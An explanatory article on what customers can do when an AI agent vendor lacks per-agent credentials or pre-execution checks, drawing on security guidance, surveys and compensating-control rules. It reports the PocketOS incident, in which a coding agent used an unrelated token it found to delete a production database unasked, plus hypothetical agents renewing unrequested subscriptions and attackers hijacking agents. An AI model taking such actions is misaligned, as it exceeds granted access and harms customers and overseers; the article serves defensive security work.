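# What to do when an AI agent vendor cannot provide a required safety control

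## What does it mean for a vendor not to provide a safety control?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only replies with text. Companies use agents to sort support tickets, update customer records, process invoices and write code. Many buy the agent from another company, the vendor, or use one that runs on the vendor's servers. The customer is the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for its effects. Most customers had security rules before they had agents, and at some point someone checks the product against those rules and finds that a required control is missing.

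A model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is the agent's request for another system to read, change or send something, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The other system accepts these requests only from a login it recognises. That login is often a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Several programs may share it.

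An agent with a valid login can still use it for something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent may well renew it to keep the work going. Its permissions cover both the payee and the amount, so nothing stops the payment, and the company now has a contract that nobody asked for. Conventional software would have stopped because a renewal falls outside its rules, and an employee would probably have asked someone.

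The two controls that matter most here are per-agent credentials and pre-execution enforcement. A per-agent credential is a login or token that only one agent holds, so the customer can separately limit and trace that agent's actions and revoke its access. Pre-execution enforcement is a check outside the model that can block a tool call before it takes effect. OpenAI separates enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends escalation, and warns against relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must never happen automatically. A vendor that offers only a well-written system prompt and a reviewing model has therefore not provided pre-execution enforcement.

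*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, two American agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates, and that a central system check identity and authorisation on every request. Even for agents with every control in place, it advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to assume that they may behave unexpectedly until standards and testing methods mature.

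The guidance is still advice. The agencies present it as general material and disclaim any use of it as legal advice. *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI*, by Kiteworks, a company that sells data-access controls for agents, goes too far in arguing that the guidance turns a research finding into a compliance failure. But Kiteworks is probably right that auditors will start to cite the guidance.

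Security teams already have terms for dealing with a requirement they cannot meet as written. A compensating control is a different measure that does the job of the required one. An exception is a recorded, time-limited decision to operate without the required control. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the substitute measures are in place. A customer with a strong compensating control can argue that it still meets the purpose of the requirement. If the substitute is weak, the customer usually also needs an exception, which means conceding that the purpose is not met.

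### Who controls what

Whether the customer can close a gap depends mostly on who runs the harness. OpenAI sells models and hosted agents, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided, but it uses the familiar division from cloud computing.

In one arrangement, the customer runs the agent on its own infrastructure and manages the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the model provider only processes the data the customer sends. If the agent software lacks a feature, the customer can usually build a workaround.

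In the other arrangement, the vendor's platform runs the agent and its harness. The vendor is then largely responsible for the infrastructure, the security of the service and keeping customers' data separate. The customer still decides who may invoke the agent, which data and applications it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve its actions. If the platform stores the credentials, the vendor has to protect them and enforce the access they give, while the customer has to limit that access and check that the limits hold.

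In a mixed arrangement, a hosted harness sends its requests through a connector or gateway inside the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI says the customer remains responsible for such a gateway even when a remote agent starts the request. Because the customer runs the gateway, it can add a check there when the vendor doesn't provide a control.

| Arrangement | Per-agent credential | Pre-execution enforcement |
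|---|---|---|
| Customer runs the agent | Customer can issue one from its own identity system | Customer can put a check between the harness and the tools |
| Vendor runs the agent, calls pass through the customer's gateway | Customer can hold a separate credential in the gateway | Customer can check every call that takes this route |
| Vendor runs the agent, which calls the customer's systems directly | Vendor must support it; customer can still restrict the account | Customer can check requests only where they arrive |
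| Vendor runs the agent inside the vendor's own product | Vendor only | Vendor only |

The case in the bottom row is difficult and common. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes it using customer data analysed by Nudge Security, which sells software for discovering such tools. Employees build agents inside project trackers, sales databases and automation tools. These agents run on the vendor's platform rather than on company devices, so security software on company laptops doesn't detect them. When an employee connects an AI tool to another cloud service, the data usually travels directly between the two services without crossing the corporate network, so it may bypass a gateway the customer has bought for AI traffic.

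The vendor may not control the whole stack. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, and almost all of them depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run only on OpenAI models. A business that deploys a Breeze agent cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the agent. Some vendors would therefore have to ask their own supplier for a missing control.

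### Four kinds of gap

"The vendor cannot provide the control" can describe several situations, and the customer should find out which one applies before designing a substitute.

Sometimes the control does not exist. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of the 30 products they studied. They found none for four products that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some enterprise platforms, the customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers used public material and did not test the products, so they could not tell an undocumented stop button from a missing one. A customer can ask the vendor in writing whether one exists.

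Sometimes the control exists, but only on another plan or in another product. According to Markovic, some agent platforms give an agent a dedicated bot or integration account, while on others the agent works through the access of the employee who created it or through a shared team connection. Staufer and colleagues note that builder platforms such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so a control may be available but switched off. In these cases the obstacle is money, migration work or configuration, and it is hard to defend an exception made to avoid paying for a higher tier.

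A third possibility is that the vendor says the control exists but the customer cannot verify it. HubSpot reports that an outside firm ran penetration tests on Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no internal safety results for 25. OpenAI acknowledges that customers may be unable to see parts of a provider's infrastructure, and advises security teams to learn what evidence the provider can supply. Customers under contract may get to see audit reports that the public cannot, so they may be able to verify more than these findings suggest. Until they have that evidence, it is prudent to leave the control out when estimating the blast radius, which is the harm still possible with the working controls in place.

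The last kind is the easiest to miss. A control can exist, work in the demonstration and still fail open, meaning that the action goes ahead when the check does not respond. A control that fails closed blocks the action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend fail-safe defaults, with agents that stop and escalate to a person when the situation is uncertain. They also describe a similar failure in a hypothetical scenario about a support-ticket agent. The organisation grants broad access at start-up, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent relies on stored permission decisions instead of verifying each request, so the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Breeze, a real product, has a milder version of the problem: approval is on by default when a user creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run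 in background workflows without it. A feature list would record the control as present in both cases. To find out what happens, the customer has to make the check fail on purpose and try every way the agent can start.

### How common the gaps are

The best evidence about vendors comes from Staufer and colleagues, who looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. Enterprise agents, the category most relevant here, had the largest share of empty fields, at 69 of 104 (66%). Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. The figures are almost a year old in a market that changes quickly, and they measure disclosure more directly than safety.

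Surveys of customers are newer and more numerous, and two with very different samples agree fairly well about identity. Postman, which sells tools for building APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about a third of the companies give every agent its own identity, three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program, and about four in ten respondents have not worked out how agent credentials should function. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, collected 228 responses in January 2026 for a survey that the identity vendor Aembit paid for and helped to write. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 36% of these organisations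 give an agent a dedicated identity and 43% use a shared or generic service account, with many doing both.

Attribution is patchy in the same survey, but less so than the headline figure suggests. The press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% cannot clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. The full results show that this 68% is everyone who did not answer "very clearly", and that 69% of respondents agreed they can trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it.

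Automated enforcement before an agent acts is less common than human approval. For high-impact actions, Baron reports that 32% of organisations use runtime checks and 53% use human approval, while 7% have no clear way to revoke an agent's access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports a lower figure for approval, nearly four in ten, from a survey of more than 500 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training body with no identity product to sell. On either figure, many organisations already rely on people for work that software might do.

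The most alarming percentages come from a vendor, Kiteworks, and should be labelled as vendor figures. Its *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*, based on a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders, reports that 63% of organisations cannot enforce limits on the purposes for which an agent acts and that 60% cannot quickly stop a misbehaving one. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), based on a survey of 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026, reports that 70% lack a kill switch for AI and only 26% bind agents to a purpose. Kiteworks treats the newer numbers as a check on the older ones, but lacking a formal kill switch is different from being unable to stop an agent quickly, so the difference between 60% and 70% doesn't prove that controls have got worse. The later report also gives its headline readiness index as 18 in one place and 16.2 in another. It is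 plausible that many organisations lack these controls, but no decision should depend on the exact percentages.

Excess access is also common, at least by customers' own account. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports on a survey by 1Password, a password-manager company, of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. Agents reach data they aren't approved to access at about four in ten organisations. Among developers who use agents, 33% said their company had suffered a breach or incident tied to software logins with too many privileges.

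Nearly all these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they measured. A bigger problem is that the surveys measure which controls customers have in place, which is only loosely related to what vendors offer. A company may share a service account because the product supports nothing else, or because a separate login would have taken a week to set up. Baron found that 20% of organisations need four to ten days of engineering work to handle authentication for a typical agent, and suggests that shared accounts may become a practical shortcut. Postman's data suggest the same. Among companies that design their APIs before the software around them, which are generally better organised, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that do not design this way at all. Pogorelec notes that the better-organised companies also run many more agents. The share of missing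 controls caused by vendors is therefore unknown, and a customer should rule out its own configuration before blaming the product.

If the vendor really cannot supply the control, the customer usually does four things. It adds its own compensating controls. It narrows the agent's scope by limiting the data the agent can read, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. It requires human approval before each consequential action runs. And it gets the vendor to agree to a committed migration date, by which the vendor must supply the missing control and the customer must move to it.

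## What do per-agent credentials and pre-execution enforcement do, and what is lost without them?

A customer needs to know what the missing control would have done before it can judge a substitute. Per-agent credentials and pre-execution enforcement are easy to confuse because either can block an agent's action. A credential determines which requests another system will accept from the agent, and someone sets those limits before the agent starts work. Pre-execution enforcement checks the specific details of each tool call before it runs. For example, a credential may let an agent create purchase orders, but a pre-execution check may still refuse one order because the supplier is not on the approved list.

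### How an agent gets its own credential

The simplest per-agent credential is a separate login that the customer or the vendor creates for each agent. This is a big improvement on a shared service account, but the login can stay valid for months and works regardless of what the agent is doing. OpenAI describes a fuller version in which the agent receives its authority in stages.

First, the agent's runtime (the running program and the server or container that hosts it) proves its identity, for instance with a certificate that no other program holds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that the agent prove it is running the expected, unmodified code, and that systems reject any agent or key missing from a central registry. These checks establish which software is running, but not whether anyone asked it to act.

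When a clerk asks an invoice agent to process yesterday's invoices, the identity system issues a task token that ties the agent's runtime to that clerk and records the job's purpose and limits.

To access a system, the harness must exchange the task token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action, such as reading the invoice folder for the next ten minutes. If the agent later needs to submit a payment, the harness must make another exchange, which the service that issues credentials can refuse. A request outside the task can therefore fail before the agent has any access to misuse. A credential manager can keep the credential out of the context window, the text the model works from, where a malicious document might get the model to repeat it.

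One proposal that OpenAI cites for authenticating agents is still a draft, not an internet standard. A vendor that advertises "agent identity" may mean the whole chain or only the separate login, so the customer should ask which.

### Attribution, limitation, revocation and containment

A per-agent credential does four jobs, and a product can do some of them without the others.

Attribution means knowing which agent acted and for whom. OpenAI recommends a record that links the person who started the work to the runtime, the task, the action and its effect. When several programs share a service account, the receiving system logs all their actions under the same account name. Staff can try to match those entries to the harness's log by time, but this is slow and fails when two programs make similar requests at the same moment.

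Separate credentials make it possible to limit what each agent can do. A shared account must have every permission that any of its programs needs, so each program gets them all. For example, Railway, a cloud company that hosts applications and databases, provides workspace tokens that authenticate as the whole workspace rather than as a person and give access to every project in it. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to an administrator's access.

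A company can limit an agent without giving it a separate login. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announces a limit on privileges that applies only while an agent is acting for a user of Snowflake's data platform. The agent gets only the privileges that both this limit and the user's own permissions allow, so an analyst who can edit a table could use an agent that can only read it. This helps with agents that work through an employee's access, as many of the products in the previous section do.

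If each agent has its own credentials, the customer can revoke one agent's authority while everything else keeps running. Revoking a shared account cuts off every program that depends on it, and people hesitate to do that during a working day.

OpenAI points out that revoking an agent's authority is also different from stopping the agent. Stopping the agent ends its running process, but a token it has already passed to another service may still work there. Revoking the credential blocks new requests but doesn't stop jobs the other system has already accepted. Revocation can also be delayed. When a Railway user withdraws an application's access under OAuth, a common method for letting software act on a person's behalf, the application can no longer obtain new access tokens, but the ones it already has can keep working for up to an hour. In that time, an agent can make a call every few seconds.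 Deleting an ordinary Railway API token takes effect immediately. Incident responders therefore have to stop the agent, revoke its access, and then look for work still running elsewhere. A customer can test revocation in advance by trying an old token after revoking it.

Containment limits how far damage spreads when an agent is compromised or makes a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that never change or that several agents share, because a thief who steals one can pose as any of those agents. If each agent has its own key, a stolen key exposes only that agent's systems. But a separate key does little to contain an agent whose runtime can read a folder of other programs' keys, so the agent must also be isolated from those keys. According to OpenAI, this isolation comes from the environment in which the agent runs, and the harness doesn't guarantee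 it.

A separate login with administrator rights makes it easy to trace an agent's actions and revoke its access, but does almost nothing to limit what the agent can do. A customer that writes only "no per-agent credential" in its risk register has not yet worked out which of these three functions are missing.

### One tool call, from request to log

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) uses the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. If the model requests a purchase order for €7,200 with a supplier, nothing has happened outside the harness yet. Koch places the check where the harness dispatches tool calls, because software can still inspect the action there before it has any effect.

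The check looks at which agent is asking, for which task, whether the supplier's number is on the approved list, and whether the amount is above a limit. If it allows the request, the harness sends the order to the purchasing system. A denied order never reaches that system. In Koch's example, purchases above €5,000 need human approval, so the check escalates this one, and the order waits for a person to decide. Koch also mentions rewriting a request, which could mean removing an outside recipient from an email, and a log-only decision, which records the action but lets it run. Log-only on its own is therefore monitoring rather than enforcement.

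Finally, OpenAI's minimum for the log includes the person who started the task, the agent, the action and its destination, any approval, the enforcement decision and the result. The log has to distinguish a blocked attempt from a completed action. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, the API can return the same status code for a refused request as for a successful one and explain the refusal further down in the response, so a log that kept only status codes would record the refusal as a success.

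Koch also wants rule writers to specify the actor, the type of action, the resource it affects, the precondition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the rule's owner. The owner is the easiest to forget, and a rule without one tends to go out of date.

These controls work only if the check covers every call. An agent with two routes to a system can take the unguarded one, perhaps without intending to avoid the check. Coding agents are especially hard to guard because they can often run commands on a computer, and a command may contact another system directly instead of through the guarded tool. The check must also run every time, since an attacker can exploit a stored approval, as in the support-ticket scenario in the previous section. An update may also give a read-only connector the ability to write, so OpenAI advises customers to block new actions until someone has reviewed them.

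The check must also run outside the model, because a model may follow text that an attacker has hidden in an invoice instead of the rule in its prompt. A program that compares a supplier number with a list does not follow instructions in the invoice. Koch cites evidence that a model's own judgement is not a reliable safeguard. In WebGuard, frontier models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Another study found that a model's safe behaviour in text did not reliably carry over to its tool calls. These results are older than Koch's April 2026 paper, and current models probably do better. Models can also help as reviewers. Koch cites a system called ToolSafe that cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, but the remaining 35% is far too much if the action is a bank transfer.

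If the check fails open, meaning that actions go through when it breaks, anyone who can overload it can switch it off. Failing closed prevents this, but a fault in the check then stops legitimate work too. A customer might compromise by letting reads continue and blocking every change. This is reasonable for a product catalogue but a bad idea for medical records, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

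Even a check that meets all these requirements can miss a harmful combination of actions. Two €4,000 orders to the same supplier each pass a €5,000 limit, though together they exceed it. An agent may be allowed to read a customer's file and to email an outside address, but doing one after the other could leak the file's contents. Koch therefore asks whether a control can take earlier steps into account. A running total per supplier would catch the two orders. Data leaks are harder to catch because the check needs a record of what the agent has already read.

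### Which rules a check can enforce

Some requirements would never work as a check on a tool call, no matter which vendor supplied it. Koch says that a requirement is a strong candidate for enforcement at run time only when it meets four conditions:

- The check can observe the event before it happens.
- The rule is definite enough for software to apply.
- The business can tolerate the interruption.
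- A review afterwards would come too late.

A ban on orders to unapproved suppliers meets all four conditions. Koch also gives the example of requiring the agent to rank suppliers fairly and in a way they can contest. That requirement fails the second condition because no one can write fairness as a simple test on each order. Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Checking every harmless lookup by hand would fail the third condition, and people would soon find a way around it.

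The invoice agent from the previous section, which renews a subscription nobody asked it to renew, is a more difficult case. Enforcement can check the payee and the amount before the payment, but it can check whether the renewal belongs to the task only if there is a record of the task, which the task token would hold. A customer with excellent enforcement but a single shared login may therefore be unable to write the rule it most wants, one that blocks payments outside the task.

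Koch's paper proposes a method but does not test it on real deployments. The conditions seem sensible, but they are heuristics, based partly on older work about which security policies software can enforce. The fourth condition is better read as a guide to priorities, since a simple block on a reversible action does little harm. Customers can use the list to check their own rules. If an internal policy requires run-time enforcement of something that software cannot observe or define, the customer should rewrite the policy before asking a vendor for a migration date.

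### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners use a hypothetical scenario about another procurement agent to show what can happen without these controls. An organisation lets the agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and it evaluates these permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

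Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy. Someone with few privileges gets a trusted program to do what they could not do themselves.

| Missing function | What fails | Consequence for the procurement agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Nobody can link an action to the task and person behind it | The attacker's payments appear under the agent's trusted name |
| Limitation | The agent holds every permission it might ever need | One weak tool opens finance, email and contracts |
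| Revocation | Staff cannot remove one agent's access cleanly | They may have to halt purchasing to shut the attacker out |
| Containment | Other systems accept what the compromised agent sends | Agents that trust its output may act on false approvals |
| Pre-execution enforcement | A harmful call runs whenever the login permits it | No current rule stands between the attacker and a payment |

The agencies don't discuss revocation in this scenario, so that row is an inference. The agent seems to have its own identity, but the logs are still misleading because they record the right agent without showing who was directing it. A separate login would not fix this, but a task token might, because the attacker's payments would either lack a valid task or belong to an unrelated one. If the attacker hid a request inside a genuine task, only a check on the contract change or the payment itself could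 stop it.

### The PocketOS deletion

The agencies invented their procurement agent, but PocketOS is a real company. It makes software that rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026.

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. This required an API token, a key that lets software give Railway instructions. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

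PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete storage. The deleted volume held the production database, which contained the live data of PocketOS's customers. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups on the volume also appeared to be gone, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

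Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes once its chief executive was in touch with Crane that Sunday. PocketOS's customers therefore suffered a serious outage, but the permanent data loss described in Crane's first post did not happen.

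According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The support was less reassuring, because a recovery that depends on reaching the chief executive is a weak plan.

Three parties made mistakes here, and it helps to keep them apart.

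The agent deleted storage that nobody had asked it to delete, without checking what the storage contained, using a key that nobody had given it for the job. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted an instruction against destructive commands. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. So the prohibition was probably in the prompt and did not prevent the deletion. Cursor's advertised guardrails against destructive actions did not prevent it either.

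PocketOS had left a long-lived token in a file that the agent could read. Crane says the company would never have stored it there if it had known what the token could do. That is believable, but an agent working on a test system should not be able to read even a token that can only change live domains. PocketOS also had no recent backup outside Railway. Crane lists failures by Cursor, by Railway and in backup design, but says much less about how his own company handled keys.

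Railway's API let a single request delete a production database. Customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it through the website's dashboard, but not if they made it through the API. Railway had already seen this happen on 13 April, eleven days earlier, when another customer reported deleting the wrong volume through the same API call and losing production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API skipped the 48-hour safeguard and that the deletion was permanent. The customer doesn't mention an agent, so the API was dangerous for people as well.

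Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab, answering for Railway, says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Crane overstates his case, because a token limited to staging would have protected the production data. But Abdelwahab answers only part of the complaint, because Railway's tokens differ in which resources they reach, and none is limited to domain management. If PocketOS had chosen a project token for its production environment, the agent could probably still have deleted the production volume.

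A per-agent credential alone would not have prevented this. Even if PocketOS had given Cursor a perfectly configured staging login, the agent would still have found the other key. Prevention would also have required containment that kept the file with that key out of the agent's reach. A check in Cursor's harness might have worked if it could recognise that an ordinary web request, sent from a command line, would delete a database.

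Railway was in the best position to check, since every deletion had to pass through its systems. OpenAI likewise advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits. But Railway could not have enforced a rule against agents deleting production storage. As Abdelwahab explains, the request looked the same as one from a person's command line or an automated script, because the token identified only the account and not what was using it. Since Railway could not tell which requests came from agents, it could only have made a rule for everyone, such as requiring a second confirmation before any deletion of live data. That rule would meet all four of Koch's conditions: Railway can see the request in advance, the rule is clear, such deletions are rare enough that a pause would be tolerable, and, at the time, a review afterwards would have been useless.

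### What Railway changed

Railway fixed the deletion problem quickly. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already could. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. The change seems to work in practice. In August, a user called meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deletions were having no effect, then realised that Railway was holding the volumes for the 48 hours.

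This is a recovery measure, so it wouldn't have refused the agent's request. A deletion can still interrupt a service, and someone has to notice it within two days to recover the data. But the measure makes the worst case less severe, and it was probably the most valuable thing Railway could do in a week. Customers should still keep a copy of their data elsewhere. In early December 2026, Railway's *Backups* documentation still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

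Railway has not shipped the token that Crane wanted. As of 5 December 2026, it still listed account, workspace and project tokens, plus OAuth, but no token restricted to one kind of operation. Customers had been asking for something like it since before the incident. In the August forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer called dimau asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer, apparently from another user, was that Railway has none and that dimau should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which is much like the instruction PocketOS had given its agent.

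OAuth is the closest Railway comes to offering a read-only credential for an agent. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* documentation describes viewer, member and admin levels of access, which a user can grant for selected workspaces or projects. An agent with viewer access to one project is close to read-only, provided that it cannot find a stronger token on the same computer.

Railway prefers agents to connect through its MCP server, which offers them a fixed set of tools and signs them in through OAuth, so no long-lived token has to be stored in a file. Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because one tool commits and deploys pending changes, and another passes plain-language requests to Railway's own AI agent, which can carry out several steps. Railway marks the deployment tool as destructive and leaves the confirmation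 prompt to the client, which in PocketOS's case would have been Cursor.

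## What makes a substitute control good enough?

Other industries have dealt with missing controls for decades. Shops take card payments on software with a known flaw that its maker has not yet fixed, power companies run equipment too old to meet modern security rules, and airliners regularly take off with some equipment broken. Each industry has rules for these cases, and many of them stop companies from choosing a substitute just because it is easier.

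### The card industry's conditions

The most detailed conditions are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), usually called PCI DSS, which covers companies that handle card data. A company may use a compensating control only when a legitimate technical or business constraint stops it from meeting a requirement as written, and it must document that constraint. The substitute must then:

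- meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement
- defend against the same risk to a similar degree
- go beyond what the company already has to do under other PCI DSS requirements
- deal with any extra risk that comes from not following the original
- work now and in the future, because it cannot make up for a task the company missed in the past

The rule about going beyond existing requirements excludes many weak proposals. The council gives the example of a company that does not encrypt administrators' passwords as they cross the network. The company might offer its complex passwords and its lockout after failed attempts as a substitute. Neither stops an eavesdropper from reading the password, and the company was already required to have both. Customers can easily make the same mistake with agents. If several programs share a service account, keeping the logs for longer doesn't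 help, because they still don't show which program acted.

The rule about past lapses also matters for agents. A new per-agent credential identifies the agent from the day it is issued, but it doesn't help trace who made earlier changes under the shared account.

In another of the council's examples, a company is waiting for a vendor to release a security update for a flaw that can be exploited over the network. The company could isolate the affected part of its network, let only the devices that need it connect, and monitor all traffic to it for intrusions. None of these measures fixes the flaw, but together they reduce the number of people who can reach it and make an attack easier to notice. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly recommends putting more restrictive layers around any system that is unpatchable or hard to verify.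 A hosted agent that the customer cannot inspect fits that description fairly well.

The PCI Security Standards Council also provides a worksheet where the company records the constraint, the substitute, the original control's objective, the added risk, how it tested the substitute and how it will keep the substitute working. The council's June 2026 guidance, announced in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, bars assessors from assessing controls they helped design or implement. It also calls for documents that make sense without unwritten background knowledge.

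The same guidance separates constraints from preferences. A company that could meet a requirement but would rather do something else must use the customised approach, which the PCI Security Standards Council considers suitable only for organisations with mature risk management. The council also states in its slides that business convenience is not a constraint. A customer that shares a service account because a separate login would take a week to set up would probably fail this test.

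### Who has to agree

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more flexible than PCI DSS. Its SP 800-53B explains how an agency can replace a control from the companion volume SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for American federal systems. The agency should first look for a substitute in the catalogue. It must explain why it could not use the original and how the substitute gives equivalent protection, then assess and accept the remaining risk. The PCI DSS conditions have no such step for accepting risk.

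The *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), issued by New York's Department of Financial Services for banks, insurers and other financial companies, lets a company's chief information security officer (CISO) decide whether a substitute control is good enough. The CISO may approve a substitute for multi-factor authentication in writing if it is reasonably equivalent or more secure. For stored data, the company must first determine that encryption is infeasible, but the substitute then only has to be effective. Each year the CISO and the highest-ranking executive must sign a statement that the company materially complied, or one that admits where it did not and gives a timeline for fixing it.

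The weakness of this arrangement is that a CISO can approve a substitute that their own team designed. But the department has withdrawn such an option before. The older rules also let a CISO approve alternatives to encrypting data sent over external networks, and the 2023 amendment deleted that provision, probably because encryption in transit had become standard. Per-agent credentials may also become standard, so a substitute that an auditor accepts this year may not be acceptable in two years.

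Power companies have had to persuade an outside body. NERC's *Appendix 4D to the Rules of Procedure* (2016) comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability standards for the grid. It lets a company request a "technical feasibility exception" to certain cyber security requirements, but only to those on a published list. The company must show one of the following:

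- compliance is technically impossible
- compliance is operationally infeasible or would do the grid more harm than good
- the company cannot comply by the deadline, for instance because equipment is unavailable
- compliance would create safety risks that outweigh its benefits
- compliance would break another law
- compliance would cost far more than it is worth

A company whose request succeeds must still meet the requirement, but it can do so with other measures that give at least a comparable level of security. A senior manager signs the request, and a regional body, which may inspect the equipment, normally decides within 60 days. NERC's *Request for Comments* (2009) originally proposed requiring an expiry date in most cases, but by 2016 the date was optional.

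This procedure is being phased out. In March 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026) approved standards in Order No. 919 that replace "where technically feasible" with "per system capability". NERC intended that a company whose system could not perform a required action would choose an equally effective alternative on its own. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade body for electric utilities, supported the change, complaining that companies had to seek approval again to add equipment to an existing exception even when the mitigation stayed the same.

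FERC accepted that approvals could delay security work and did not insist on keeping them. But NERC had described the duty to provide an alternative only in its petition and comments, not in the standards. FERC therefore ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make companies report their exceptions, and send FERC anonymised totals every year. This would be a sensible arrangement for a company with dozens of agents. Teams could use a standard substitute without waiting for a committee's approval, as long as the company had written criteria and someone kept count of the exceptions.

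### Flying with broken equipment

Aviation has the clearest rules of this kind. For each type of airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master list of equipment that is allowed to be out of order in flight. Each airline uses it to write its own minimum equipment list, which can be no looser than the master list and needs FAA approval. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the airline's list has to work.

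If an aircraft's weather radar fails, for example, the airline may still be able to fly it, but not at night or in cloud on a route where it expects thunderstorms that the radar would have detected. This restriction keeps the aircraft away from the conditions in which the radar matters, so the airline doesn't have to install a second-best radar. A placard tells the next crew that the radar is broken, and the list sets a deadline for the repair. Airlines must also consider combinations of faults, since two that are acceptable separately may be dangerous together.

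| Rules | Who agrees | How strong the substitute must be | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | The assessor | Similar level of defence | Until the next annual assessment |
| NIST SP 800-53B | The official who accepts the risk | Equivalent or comparable protection | No fixed term |
| New York | The CISO | Reasonably equivalent or more secure; for stored data, effective | Review at least once a year |
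| NERC, 2016 procedure | A regional body | At least comparable security | Until any expiry date; the company must report material changes |
| Minimum equipment list | The FAA, in advance | Conditions and limits for each item | Usually 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on the item |

### What carries over to agents

The weather radar rule also works well for AI agents. If a vendor can't check an agent's payments, the customer may be able to limit the agent to work that involves no payments. This is often safer than imitating the missing check.

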